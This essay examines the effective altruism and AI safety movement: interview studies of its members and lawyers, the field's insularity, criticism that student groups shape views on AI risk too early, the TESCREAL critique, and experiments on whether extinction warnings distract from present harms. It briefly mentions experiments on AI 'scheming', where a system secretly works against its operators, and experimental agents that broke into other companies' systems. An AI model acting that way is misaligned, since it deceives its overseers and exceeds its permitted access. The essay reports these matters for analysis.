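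The study is especially useful because it compares AI with two of the movement's other causes, tropical diseases and meat grown from animal cells. In both fields, outsiders drew up their own rankings, which specialists sometimes resented. One interviewee guessed that effective altruists made up 20 to 40 per cent of the cultured meat community. A scientist in that field welcomed the money but disliked the "dogmatic thinking", and another critic described non-experts "making some little, tiny equation" to justify their spending. Effective altruists' confidence in fields where they lack credentials is therefore common across the movement and did not begin with its turn to AI.

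Outsiders could correct the movement's mistakes about medicine more easily than its mistakes about AI. In 2012 Giving What We Can revised its estimate of what deworming treatments achieve after others found serious errors in the figures behind it. Nobody can similarly check an estimate of how much a grant reduces the chance of extinction, so a self-taught forecaster of AI disaster can stay wrong for much longer than a self-taught expert on deworming.

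### Lawyers whose clients do not exist yet

The movement's way of reasoning has also reached law, a profession with strict credentials. *Existential Advocacy*, by Bliss, reports on 53 interviews and time spent inside the Legal Priorities Project, a research organisation that works on law and the long-run future. The lawyers Bliss studied want to speak for future generations, who, as one interviewee put it, "don't get to chime in because: no time travel", whereas lawyers who want social change usually speak for people who have suffered a wrong.

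The lawyers Bliss studied have no client to instruct them, so they choose their work by what Bliss calls the "priorities methodology". They use a formal process to select goals and then legal strategies, looking for the largest effect and trying to guard against their own biases. Effective altruists choose causes in a very similar way, and the lawyers reached the same conclusion, that AI is the leading threat. The method is harder to use for building a large movement of lawyers, since most people volunteer for a cause they already care about, and Bliss reports tension on this point.

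Bliss's university paid for the research, which avoids one conflict of interest, but the Legal Priorities Project had to grant access. The study is good evidence of how these lawyers decide what to work on but weaker evidence that they have changed the law, although Bliss credits the wider movement with helping to establish some new legal mechanisms. Lawmakers who heard about existential risk often asked how they could think about it with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat".

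### What officials thought before 2023

Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, put similar questions to the people such advocates hope to persuade. In late 2019 and 2020 they interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and others worked for companies or campaign groups.

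The interviewees were deeply sceptical about governments' defences. One AI policy author did not know how anyone would respond to a big international crisis involving AI. A government adviser predicted in late 2019 that the world would take pandemics seriously only after one had happened. Interviewees blamed short funding cycles, rivalry between states and lack of time, and one compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs.

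Interviewees thought their senior colleagues would doubt the dangers, even if they themselves did not. One said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" leaders and that people in ordinary risk management would find it "too far out", and suggested calling it "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another, who had left the civil service for a nonprofit, hoped that within three to five years people could mention existential risk to a four-star general without sounding like a "doomsday prepper". It took about that long for Sunak to quote the extinction statement at the Royal Society, in October 2023.

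Several interviewees thought that whoever supplies the early vocabulary for a new policy subject has a good chance of shaping the later debate, because politicians have not yet taken sides. That fits what happened with the word "frontier" in Britain in 2023. One interviewee also described influencing a decision. A senior aide to a member of Congress, who reportedly neither cared about nor understood the issue, became convinced that the government was neglecting a catastrophic risk. The interviewee helped the aide change a few words in a directive, and a significant sum went to research on the ethics of the subject. The interviewee is anonymous, so nobody can check the story or tell whether effective altruists had any part in it.

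Nathan and Hyams recruited their 16 participants through trusted contacts and direct approaches to organisations, then asked for further names. This gave them access to very senior people, but it probably favoured those already interested in the subject. They don't claim that the results hold for policymakers in general. The interviews do show that some people in and around government were worried about their defences well before ChatGPT, so Sunak's advisers in 2023 were not starting with a wholly indifferent civil service.

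### Coherent or quarrelling

Ahmed's team describes one coherent community, while Taillandier and colleagues describe people who disagreed about whose welfare matters most, how to improve it and whether the money should go to AI. The accounts differ partly because the researchers studied different people. Interviews with effective altruists in general will include people who would rather fund malaria nets, but a study of AI safety leaves most of them out.

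Even people committed to AI safety disagree a good deal. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts and found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected. Seven at least partly accepted the familiar story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality, failing institutions or a gradual loss of human influence. When asked about the community's mistakes, they named relying too much on theory, being too insular, putting people off with extreme views and supporting the leading AI companies. Some thought campaigning for a pause had been a mistake, and others regretted that the field had ignored policy for so long.

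McLean deliberately sought a range of opinion, so the disagreement looks larger than it would in a random sample. All 17 interviewees accepted to some extent that AI could be an existential risk. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised it. The interviews therefore give a fair idea of what insiders argue about, but they don't show which side is winning.

Both descriptions can be right. Members of an epistemic community share values and methods but can use them to reach different conclusions, as physicists do. Bliss lists "supportive dissent" among the norms of the existential-risk lawyers. Ahmed emphasizes the community's coherence but also says it is very divided over regulation. People who agree that loss of control is the great danger can put it on a government's agenda together, then disagree about whether the government should license AI, test it or ban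 it, which seems to be much like what happened in Britain in 2023.

| Study | Evidence | Period | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taillandier and colleagues | 46 interviews, plus 15 on AI safety | 2016–2021 for the 46 | Few recent recruits |
| Nathan and Hyams | 16 interviews | Late 2019 to 2020 | Officials with no interest in the subject |
| Ahmed's team | Forums, forecasts, papers, prizes and interviews | From 2022 | No comparison with other fields |
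| Bliss | 53 interviews and fieldwork in one organisation | Came out in 2024 | Evidence from the lawmakers' side |
| McLean | 17 interviews | March 2023 to February 2024 | MIRI staff and outright sceptics |

The age of these interviews is a bigger problem than their sample sizes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to the MATS research programme rose about twentyfold in three years. Most people now in AI safety may therefore have arrived after the earlier interviews, by which time the field was better paid and much less eccentric, and they may never have read any moral philosophy. The officials have changed too, since Britain now has an institute whose staff study loss of control. Researchers would have to interview both groups again, ideally along with people who have left the field, to find out whether the old descriptions still fit.

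### Forums or journals

Others besides McLean's interviewees have called the field insular. Much AI safety research appears first on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, and some of it never reaches a journal or conference. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must earn the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough.

Speed is the best argument for this arrangement. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, while a forum post can get detailed comments within days. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". Formal review in computer science also works poorly, with overworked referees handing papers to ChatGPT. The alternative for many researchers may not be more open, either. A former OpenAI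 employee described policy, communications and legal staff there checking papers for anything unflattering to the company.

Other reasons for staying away from journals are less impressive. Krueger, the academic who helped plan the British taskforce's research, listed the ones he had heard from AI safety researchers outside universities: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, they were too busy, and nobody wanted to write them.

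One drawback is wasted work. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models keep rediscovering existing methods. Another drawback is that friends may convince one another too easily. A group of researchers drew this lesson from research on ape language fifty years ago, when scientists read too much into what the animals did. The group fears that a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect dangerous AI may be making the same mistake in experiments on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its operators. They want stricter experiments because they take the danger seriously.

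Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the movement's money pays for at least some criticism of its own circle. Some researchers also dissent openly. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the fashion for studying models' inner workings "misguided" and blamed it on the tastes of grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders.

In July 2026 the engineer Keivan Navaie proposed a common code of research practice in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026). Its eight principles include independent verification and a proper account of uncertainty. Researchers would publish as much as they safely could, on a four-level scale that allows for dangerous details and trade secrets. The code is meant to let outsiders inspect and challenge the evidence behind a safety claim, but it does not certify that any AI system is safe.

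Navaie examined ten alignment papers to test the need for outside checks. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, which fits the candour that interviewers found. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. This is weak evidence of a problem, because a paper announcing a new result in any field can rarely cite someone else's replication of it. Navaie also coded all ten papers alone and had no comparison group of ordinary machine-learning papers. A larger study, with a second coder, is under way. A fairer test would follow important alignment results for a few years after publication and count how many of them an unconnected team had tried to reproduce.

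Navaie expects nobody will want to adopt the code first, because a careful group would publish later than its rivals. Funders could change that by making replication a condition of their grants. Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the field's donations, so it could do much of this alone.

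## The criticism that students' views on AI risk are shaped too early

Friends in a small field can convince one another too easily, and critics think the danger is greatest in student groups, whose members are young and new to the subject. Their argument has five steps:

1. Groups reach students before the students have met other views of AI risk.
2. The groups' material gives mostly one side.
3. Money, jobs and friendship go to students who agree.
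4. As a result, students' beliefs follow these rewards more than the evidence.
5. Some of the students then take jobs in AI companies and governments, where their beliefs affect everyone else.

Critics emphasise different parts of the process that shapes students' views. A Washington Post article, carried by the Anchorage Daily News in July 2023, is mostly about money and careers. AI ethics researchers object mainly to what the material leaves out. The Harvard Salient, a conservative student publication, argued in November 2026 that national organisations had turned Harvard into "an ideological conversion institute". Former organisers offer the most detailed criticism, describing how they came to agree and what they then did to other students. There is good evidence that groups reward agreement, but much less evidence that these rewards cause students to hold the beliefs.

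### Reaching students early

The movement recruits at universities partly because students are young. *The Importance of Building EA Communities at Universities*, a set of slides for possible organisers, describes university as a "critical window" when people are "not locked in". The aim for 2024 was for most students at the top 200 universities to hear about effective altruism. According to the Salient, paid organisers were told to promote programmes that reach new students even before orientation. The recruiting continued in summer 2026, when Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 443* joked that "our conspiracy" wanted its tentacles in Duke, Vanderbilt and some thirty other universities, and asked for volunteers to start AI safety groups there.

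The concern about age is strongest for programmes that take school pupils. Samuel Ratnam, who attended the Non-Trivial Fellowship, told 34th Street Magazine that its worksheets feel like they "indoctrinate you into an ideology". He later returned as a facilitator and tried to win other pupils over to AI safety, and he remains in the field as an alignment researcher.

University students are adults who choose to attend, and since ChatGPT most of them have had some experience of AI to compare with what a group tells them. Early persuasion also happens outside AI. Brian Berkey, a professor at Penn's business school, read Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* at 18 and was "gripped by it". For the rest of college he lived mainly on cheap ramen so that he could give money away, and he still donates what he saves on travel and meals. Few people would want universities to keep Singer's essay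 from first-year students. But a philosophy teacher would normally assign some of Singer's critics too, and the objectors want roughly the same from AI safety groups.

### What the material leaves out

The introductory courses of BlueDot and MIT's student group spend far longer on the case for alarm about AI than on objections to it. *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), a resignation post by a former president of Columbia University's effective altruism group, describes how such a course can feel from the inside. Columbia's eight-week course moved from charity and animals to extinction, longtermism and AI. One week was for participants' own opinions, but anyone who criticised the movement might then have to listen to the facilitator defend it for several minutes. The former president admits to exaggerating but considers the description close to the truth.

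At the end of one course, the president asked five participants to name the most pressing problem. Two said global health, one said climate change, and two said AI safety, although neither of the last two had a background in AI. The president thought their reasoning must have gone wrong. Commenters had some reason to disagree. One thought two out of five was weak evidence of groupthink, and another asked whether people need a background in climate science to put climate change first.

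Asking whether believers can argue the other side is more informative. One commenter asked a few people with careers in longtermist work for the strongest arguments against longtermism, and none could say much. Philosophers still dispute longtermism, so the case for it is not as obvious as the case for gravity, though these people may have struggled to argue against it because they thought it was obvious.

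Timnit Gebru objects to the choice of subject. "The conversation is just hijacked," she told the Post. She and other AI ethics researchers want more attention for racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage, and for models that use artists' work without payment. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that such harms deserve a robust response, but that they and the larger danger have the same cause, AI systems that don't behave as their programmers intended, and that too few people were working on the larger danger. His answer fits the mortgage algorithms better than the use of artists' work, because a company that trains a model on that work without paying has done what it meant to do. A course about unintended behaviour will therefore probably miss that harm, even if its teachers are fair.

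Paul Edwards, who helped design Stanford's class on human extinction, was more worried about who checks the material. He liked how readable the writing on the movement's forums was, but thought that "the academic world is being cut out".

### Money, jobs and friends

The former president of Columbia's effective altruism group had been involved for three months when the movement flew them to San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat. The recruit had about thirty one-to-one conversations at the conference, then spent several days with people who nearly all put AI safety first. There was no time to look up counterarguments. The recruit went home a self-declared longtermist and took months to "sober up". In the meantime, people at the movement's events approved of the new opinion and expected anyone who doubted it to explain why.

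The recruit became president soon afterwards and began giving out the same rewards. The new president encouraged the two participants who had named AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and didn't follow up with the other three, all without anyone having to demand agreement.

Another former organiser replied with a nearly identical story from a different university, and was sure that funding would have been available "as long as I lied and said I prioritized AI safety". The organiser wasn't willing to lie, so we don't know whether an honest application would have failed. A more senior commenter, apparently MacAskill, admitted feeling pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. He thought local groups might make this worse because they can count new AI safety researchers more easily than people who have thought hard and reached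 their own conclusions.

The Salient makes a stronger claim, that groups ultimately help only students who profess "absolute fidelity" to effective altruism. It cites the career help that Harvard's group advertises and the openings at AI safety organisations available to students through Kairos, a nonprofit that supports AI safety groups. These are real incentives, but offering AI safety jobs to people interested in AI safety is not a loyalty test. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a faculty adviser to the Harvard group, said he knew of no such test, though he might not know, since he also said the group doesn't consult him on its decisions. In a reply to the Columbia post, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism's university groups team said the team most often refused to support groups because their organisers agreed with the movement's ideas without understanding them, which is some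 evidence against the claim.

The Salient's criticism of paid outsiders is better supported. Nest's two founders advise the Harvard group, and Nest has advertised for full-time "community builders" at $90,000 to $110,000 a year. One founder, Sarah Bluhm, told the Salient that Nest provides advice and resources, while student leaders choose their own officers and programme. The other, Matt Reardon, said that staff might also arrange guest speakers, or meet students individually and recommend reading. The Salient calls this "double-speak". Both accounts could be true, but an adult who finds the speakers and suggests the readings has a lot of influence over what students hear. Reardon also had no objection to staff attending classes where they were welcome, though that falls well short of the "fake students" in the Salient's article.

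In December 2024 the Centre was paying just two full-time university organisers, according to its post *What do Open Philanthropy's recent changes mean for university group organizers?* That figure gives some context for the spending the Salient called "massive".

Believing in AI risk can also be hard on students. Hazem Hassan, who revived Penn's club, told 34th Street Magazine that many people in the movement have mental health problems because they believe the world may end within ten years and nobody around them does. AI risk has made Hassan less excited about the far future, though he adds that this doesn't make the ideas wrong. *Quadratic Reciprocity's Shortform* calls the movement "lackluster" even apart from AI, partly because of its effect on students and younger people.

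### Whether the rewards explain the beliefs

As with the movement's survey, much of the agreement could be due to doubters leaving. If 100 students join, 30 of them already worried about AI, and 20 of those 30 stay but only 10 of the other 70 do, the worried share rises from 30 to 67 per cent even if nobody changes their mind. Columbia's former president suspected that something similar was happening, and that the post overestimated how much facilitators influence people. The students who became most involved had often arrived with similar views.

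Some people leave because of how members treat them. 34th Street Magazine interviewed a woman who had attended the Atlas Fellowship, using the pseudonym Alice. On the last night, an instructor who had learned that she was a feminist took her into another room to argue about whether biology explains men's success in logical work. She ended up in tears and has since limited her contact with the movement. The argument wasn't about AI, but a community that drives people like her away also loses any objections they would have raised about AI.

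One of the former president's observations supports the critics. Every highly engaged member the president knew had settled on AI safety, except some who were already committed to animal welfare or had a strong background in biology. Perhaps students who arrive with their own cause or expertise are harder to persuade, as the argument about early shaping predicts. Gabriel Mukobi, whose first cause was animal welfare, is a counterexample.

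The problems at Columbia don't appear in every group. An organiser at the University of Waterloo in Canada had seen none of them there, but that group was small, ran no introductory course and wasn't trying to convert anybody. Some commenters said that senior effective altruists had pressed them hard for their reasons, while group leaders and other students tended to let a weak argument pass if they liked the conclusion. Much of the pressure to agree may therefore come from having beginners teach other beginners. If so, groups could reduce it with better teachers, without giving up their interest in AI.

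### From the campus to the government

According to the Post, Open Philanthropy set out to build a pipeline of young people who would enter leading companies and push for change from inside. The Post put the cost at nearly half a billion dollars, including spending on think tanks and research. The Salient says graduates of Harvard's group now include executives of national nonprofits and officials at government AI safety bodies, and calls this unacceptable.

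The risk is that many officials will make the same mistake. People with strong opinions are entitled to government jobs, and a junior official can rarely decide anything alone. But if a government consults ten specialists who all learned the subject from the same few readings, it may hear the same error ten times and take it for agreement among experts. A ministry can guard against this by hiring people who trained elsewhere, as the British taskforce did when it recruited the AI ethics specialist Rumman Chowdhury in 2023.

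Defenders point out that other organisations also recruit on campus. Banks, technology companies, churches and political parties all do so, and according to the movement's slides, the consulting firm McKinsey spends about a million per campus each year. One commenter on the Columbia post compared paid organisers to university chaplains, who are also paid to teach and mentor students. Another replied that chaplains generally don't earn above the market rate and often need a three-year degree first, so few people would take the job for the money.

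The comparison is a fair answer to anyone who objects only when effective altruists do this, but it doesn't show that the practice is good. A bank mostly wants students' labour and cares little about their views on humanity's future. A church wants to change students' beliefs, but it says so openly. Effective altruism groups promise to help students work out for themselves how to do the most good, so they have set themselves a higher standard. A commenter who had run a course at Yale found it jarring that the movement sometimes presents itself as neutral when it clearly isn't.

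The comparison therefore works best for groups that are open about recruiting. In *College EA Meetups Everywhere*, his appeal for hosts on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander told readers that the movement had asked him to recruit them.

### True beliefs and bad teaching

Maya, the hypothetical Stanford student, goes to a three-day retreat with all expenses paid. A speaker argues that nobody can yet reliably check what goals an AI system has learned, that more capable systems will be harder to stop, and that the problem therefore deserves more work. Suppose the argument is sound and persuades her. It would be odd to say the argument is worse because she attended for free.

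But it does matter whether the retreat would have persuaded Maya of a bad argument just as easily. If the speakers are so likeable and the days so full that eight in ten visitors accept whatever they are taught, her conviction is no evidence that the argument is sound. Suppose a second retreat gives visitors the best objections and time to think, and persuades eight in ten of them when an argument is sound but only two in ten when it is unsound. If Maya had thought the argument equally likely to be sound or unsound, being persuaded there should raise her confidence that it is sound to 80 per cent.

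Maya's belief could be true in both cases, but only the second retreat gives her a good reason to trust it. After the first, she is like someone who looks at a stopped clock at the right moment and has a true belief about the time but no good reason for it. Just as that person could check another clock, Maya could read a critic when she gets home, try to state the critic's case fairly, and wait a month before she changes her degree.

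Columbia's former president thought retreats prevent this kind of checking, because students spend every hour talking to new people and find it hard to shake off their new confidence afterwards. The head of the Centre's university team agreed that retreats vary a lot in their effects, but defended them as a rare chance to think about big questions and meet people who have acted on the answers. She also said students need other communities to return to. Another commenter had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation close to the rationalists, which deliberately created a similar atmosphere at its workshops. The commenter said the workshops taught people how to reason but never how to apply this to AI safety, although many staff were convinced of the danger.

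The criticism is harder to sustain when a group's warnings later become mainstream. In spring 2023 Mukobi expected AI safety to be a dinner-table topic by the end of the year. Since then experimental agents have broken into other companies' systems, and a British prime minister has warned of AI that improves itself. Edwards told the Post in 2023 that AI would not take over the computers it needed to end humanity, because there would be too many humans in the loop for 20 or 30 years. His timetable now looks overconfident, though a break-in is very far from a takeover of that kind.

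Effective altruists sometimes count this in their favour. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended the movement's New York conference, told AFP that without "those pioneers" nobody would take the issue very seriously even now, according to Khaleej Times. A commenter on the Columbia post went further, treating the movement's head start on AI as evidence that its principles, people and movement-building methods were all good.

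Early warnings that come true are some evidence that the people who gave them had good judgement. They are much weaker evidence for the student groups' recruiting methods, because the warnings came before the groups existed. A method that makes students confident would have made them just as confident if the warnings had been wrong. To judge the teaching, we would also need to know how students reacted to its weaker claims, and whether they dropped the ones that failed.

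If a student group's graduates go on to advise a government, the government's later agreement with the group partly reflects their influence, so it is weaker confirmation of the group's views. The break-ins and Geoffrey Hinton's warning are better confirmation, because neither depended on a student group. So is Edwards's partial move towards the students' view, which came from watching the technology. He still thought climate change was the bigger threat, but ChatGPT and the models that followed persuaded him that there should be room to think about AI safety.

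### Remedies

Most of the changes that critics ask for already exist somewhere.

| Practice | Who has adopted it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No pay for undergraduate organisers | Open Philanthropy, from January 2025 | Support for students who have to earn |
| Opposing views in the course | BlueDot, in one late lesson | Objections beside each main claim |
| Testing organisers on counterarguments | Centre for Effective Altruism, in interviews | The same test for students who finish a course |
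| Faculty teaching | Stanford, in a computer science class | A real role for advisers to student groups |
| Disclosed funding | Open Philanthropy, for most grants | Notice to the students themselves |

Columbia's former president had called the pay for organisers "outrageous" and said it made no difference to how seriously they did the job. A commenter feared that people paid to promote AI safety gradually come to believe in it so that they can feel honest. At the end of 2024 Open Philanthropy stopped paying part-time undergraduate organisers, including those in AI safety groups, but kept paying graduate students and covering groups' expenses. It later passed the funding of AI safety organisers to Kairos, according to Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*. The Centre for Effective Altruism's current training for organisers, the *Organizer Support Program (OSP)*, provides a mentor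 but no stipend.

The drawback is that poorer students may be unable to run a group. One organiser wrote under the Centre's announcement that a grant had mattered most in getting a new group started. Another commenter cited a British survey in which 56 per cent of full-time undergraduates had paid jobs, averaging 14.5 hours a week. Columbia's former president suggested basing pay on need, which would help, but the Centre has found need hard to establish. Nest pays graduates to do some of the same work full-time, so part of the money has moved from students to the adults who advise them.

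The Centre for Effective Altruism said in *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program*, from October 2024, that overzealous organisers are mostly a problem of the past. In the same document, it set targets for groups at ten elite universities, including Harvard, Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge. By 2026–27, each group should have at least 50 students a year finish an introductory course and at least eight new, highly engaged people take significant action. The Centre asks organisers not to chase the numbers naively, but these are the kind of easily counted results that the commenter, who may have been MacAskill, had warned about. The targets also imply modest powers of persuasion, since a group could meet them even if more than 80 per cent of the students who finished the course never became highly engaged.

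Nest responds in its founding statement by describing groups as platforms on which students form their own views about the most important problems. *Pluralistic EA Stewardship*, a 2026 post that recommends Nest to organisers, suggests that they look for people who already like the movement's basic ideas and not try to persuade the rest. That would reduce the pressure on students, but it could make groups even more uniform, because doubters would never join. A group that follows this advice needs to bring in outside critics.

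Disclosure is easy, but a public database doesn't help students who have never heard of it. Pinker didn't know that Nest was connected to the Harvard group he advises. A group could name its funders and paid advisers on the invitation to its first dinner. Irreplaceable, the campaign behind the October walkouts, could name its donors too.

Pinker also said he would step down if he thought the Harvard group cared more about longtermism and "AI doomerism" than about effective philanthropy, but an adviser whom nobody consults is unlikely to learn this in time. Stanford offered a better model in 2023, when Edwards said that a postdoctoral fellow would teach AI alignment in the computer science department as "a regular Stanford class". Such a course can also be biased, but its students can argue that the danger is small without risking a conference invitation or a circle of friends.

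## Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other concerns, from experiments and polls

Timnit Gebru's complaint that talk of extinction has hijacked the conversation extends well beyond student reading lists. Critics of effective altruism argue that attention and money are limited, and that the movement's focus on extinction has drawn both away from biased algorithms, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. This crowding-out claim has four parts: the public's worries, researchers' work, donors' money and the law. Each needs different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

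### The case that something was lost

The harms critics have in mind are well documented. For example, an algorithm used in American health care referred too few Black patients for extra help. Wealthy people rarely suffer this kind of harm. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), which sets out criticisms of alignment research, reports a suspicion that elites dwell on extinction because it is the one AI disaster that would also affect them.

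In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, published in Wired a month after FTX collapsed, Gebru (2022) argued that the movement was driving AI research and had created a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. This is a more serious charge than distraction, because it would mean the movement added to present harms as well as neglecting them.

The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch makes a more careful case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that AI poses long-term risks but object that, once longtermists count all future people, no violation of rights today can matter as much as even a small chance of extinction. They also think longtermists may overlook indirect dangers. Violations of rights could erode democracy, and weakened democracies might then fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone's survival.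 They admit that showing such a bias would take empirical research.

Their first argument is a good one against strong longtermism, but the movement's donors don't apply that philosophy strictly. Coefficient Giving's largest-ever grant paid for malaria nets.

*Nature* joined the critics in 2023 with an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, defends serious discussion of existential risk from AI. Both could be right, since a subject can deserve attention and still draw it away from other concerns.

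Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other concerns depends on whether the total attention given to AI is fixed. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings a year on AI, nine of them on present harms. After hearing the warnings, it gives four hearings to loss of control. If it still holds ten, the number on present harms falls to six. If the warnings lead it to hold sixteen, the number on present harms rises to twelve, even though their share falls from 90 to 75 per cent. A falling share therefore doesn't prove that present harms got less attention, although critics often cite falling shares, which are real in some places.

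### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru also has a theory about why people who fear extinction would neglect racism. In 2023 she and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven sets of ideas popular in Silicon Valley. Transhumanists want to enhance humans with technology. Extropians and cosmists want humans, or the minds that come after them, to spread through space. Singularitarians expect people to create superhuman intelligence fairly soon. The other three are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

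Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build AGI back to eugenics, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. Jaiswal (2025), summarising their argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes two waves of eugenics. Eugenicists in the first wave tried to improve the population by controlling who had children, and those in the second hope to do so with technology. Gebru and Torres also compare the bundle to a religion, because its followers expect AGI to bring either paradise or apocalypse. They argue that fear of apocalypse makes believers want to build AGI first, rather than deterring them.

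Some of the links are solid. Torres says in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the acronym was convenient because the same people kept turning up under several of the headings. Bostrom's institute, for instance, shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) reports that Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

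But as a history of effective altruism, the thesis leaves out the movement's roots in famine relief and charity research. The fear of intelligent machines is also older than longtermism. The philosopher Seth Lazar objects that the label ignores many other strands in the history of AI.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article in a magazine close to the movement, Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all seven. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to enhance humans or settle space. The TESCREAL label covers both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, yet Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks delay would cost lives. Brennan concedes that the label is useful for describing what the two men share, such as the assumption that AI will largely determine the future. An outsider reading either of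 them could easily miss how unusual that assumption is.

An idea's origins also don't determine whether it is true. The eugenicists Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed correlation and regression, and researchers use both to measure racial bias in algorithms. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual. People who expect AI to threaten humanity within thirty years will put it first, whatever their philosophy, while others will worry more about the climate. Torres, after all, supports a moratorium on AI research, as many AI safety campaigners do.

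So the thesis describes fairly well who knew whom in the early days of AGI, but it doesn't explain well why a particular official or student worries about AGI now. It also can't show whether that worry displaced other concerns, which requires measurement.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction crowd out other concerns about AI. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. All the participants came from the survey platform Prolific, in samples balanced for gender and ideology.

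In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human survival. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

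Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to cause or be capable of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up two things, so the second experiment asked separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third asked all three questions. The table shows how reading about extinction changed the ratings.

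| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
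| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted their P-values for the number of tests.

Six of the last seven changes in the table are positive, whereas all seven should be negative if extinction headlines distracted people. The exception comes from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Distraction would produce this kind of drop, since bias may seem minor beside the end of the world, but the third experiment was larger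 and found no such effect.

In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study as support for the claim in the post's title. It also notes that Hoes had called extinction fears "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had probably ran against the result. The first experiment fits the idea that one worry about AI increases others, because extinction headlines also raised concern about immediate harms, but the third gives that idea little support.

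Reading five headlines in a few minutes is a narrow test of the critics' claim, which concerns years of coverage. By February 2024 the control group had already lived through the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Rating scales also let participants give every danger the highest score, whereas newspapers have limited space. Participants did rank outcomes too, but the main findings on distraction come from the ratings. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes stated the conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

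Extinction warnings may not have moved the public enough to distract it from other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not produced sustained mobilisation. People avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

That was before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. In the 2026 Politico poll, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. People seem to have kept their older worries, since most people in another survey disliked the rapid building of data centres, and students at the October walkouts still talked mostly about everyday harms. Nothing in either poll suggests that warnings of extinction crowded out these worries, so the critics are probably wrong about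 the public's concern. But neither poll followed both kinds of worry over time, so they can't rule it out.

### Research

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work apart. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* maps co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. The links between the fields depend on very few people and papers, with 5 per cent of papers accounting for more than 85 per cent of the connections.

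The division may be a little less sharp than that sounds. The study sorted papers by keyword, and by that measure 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. Separation also doesn't show that one field crowds out the other, because two groups that rarely meet may compete for the same posts and conference places, or they may draw on different people.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a November study, provides better evidence on displacement. It covers 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences from 2020 to 2025. A language model sorted the papers by main focus, based on their titles and abstracts.

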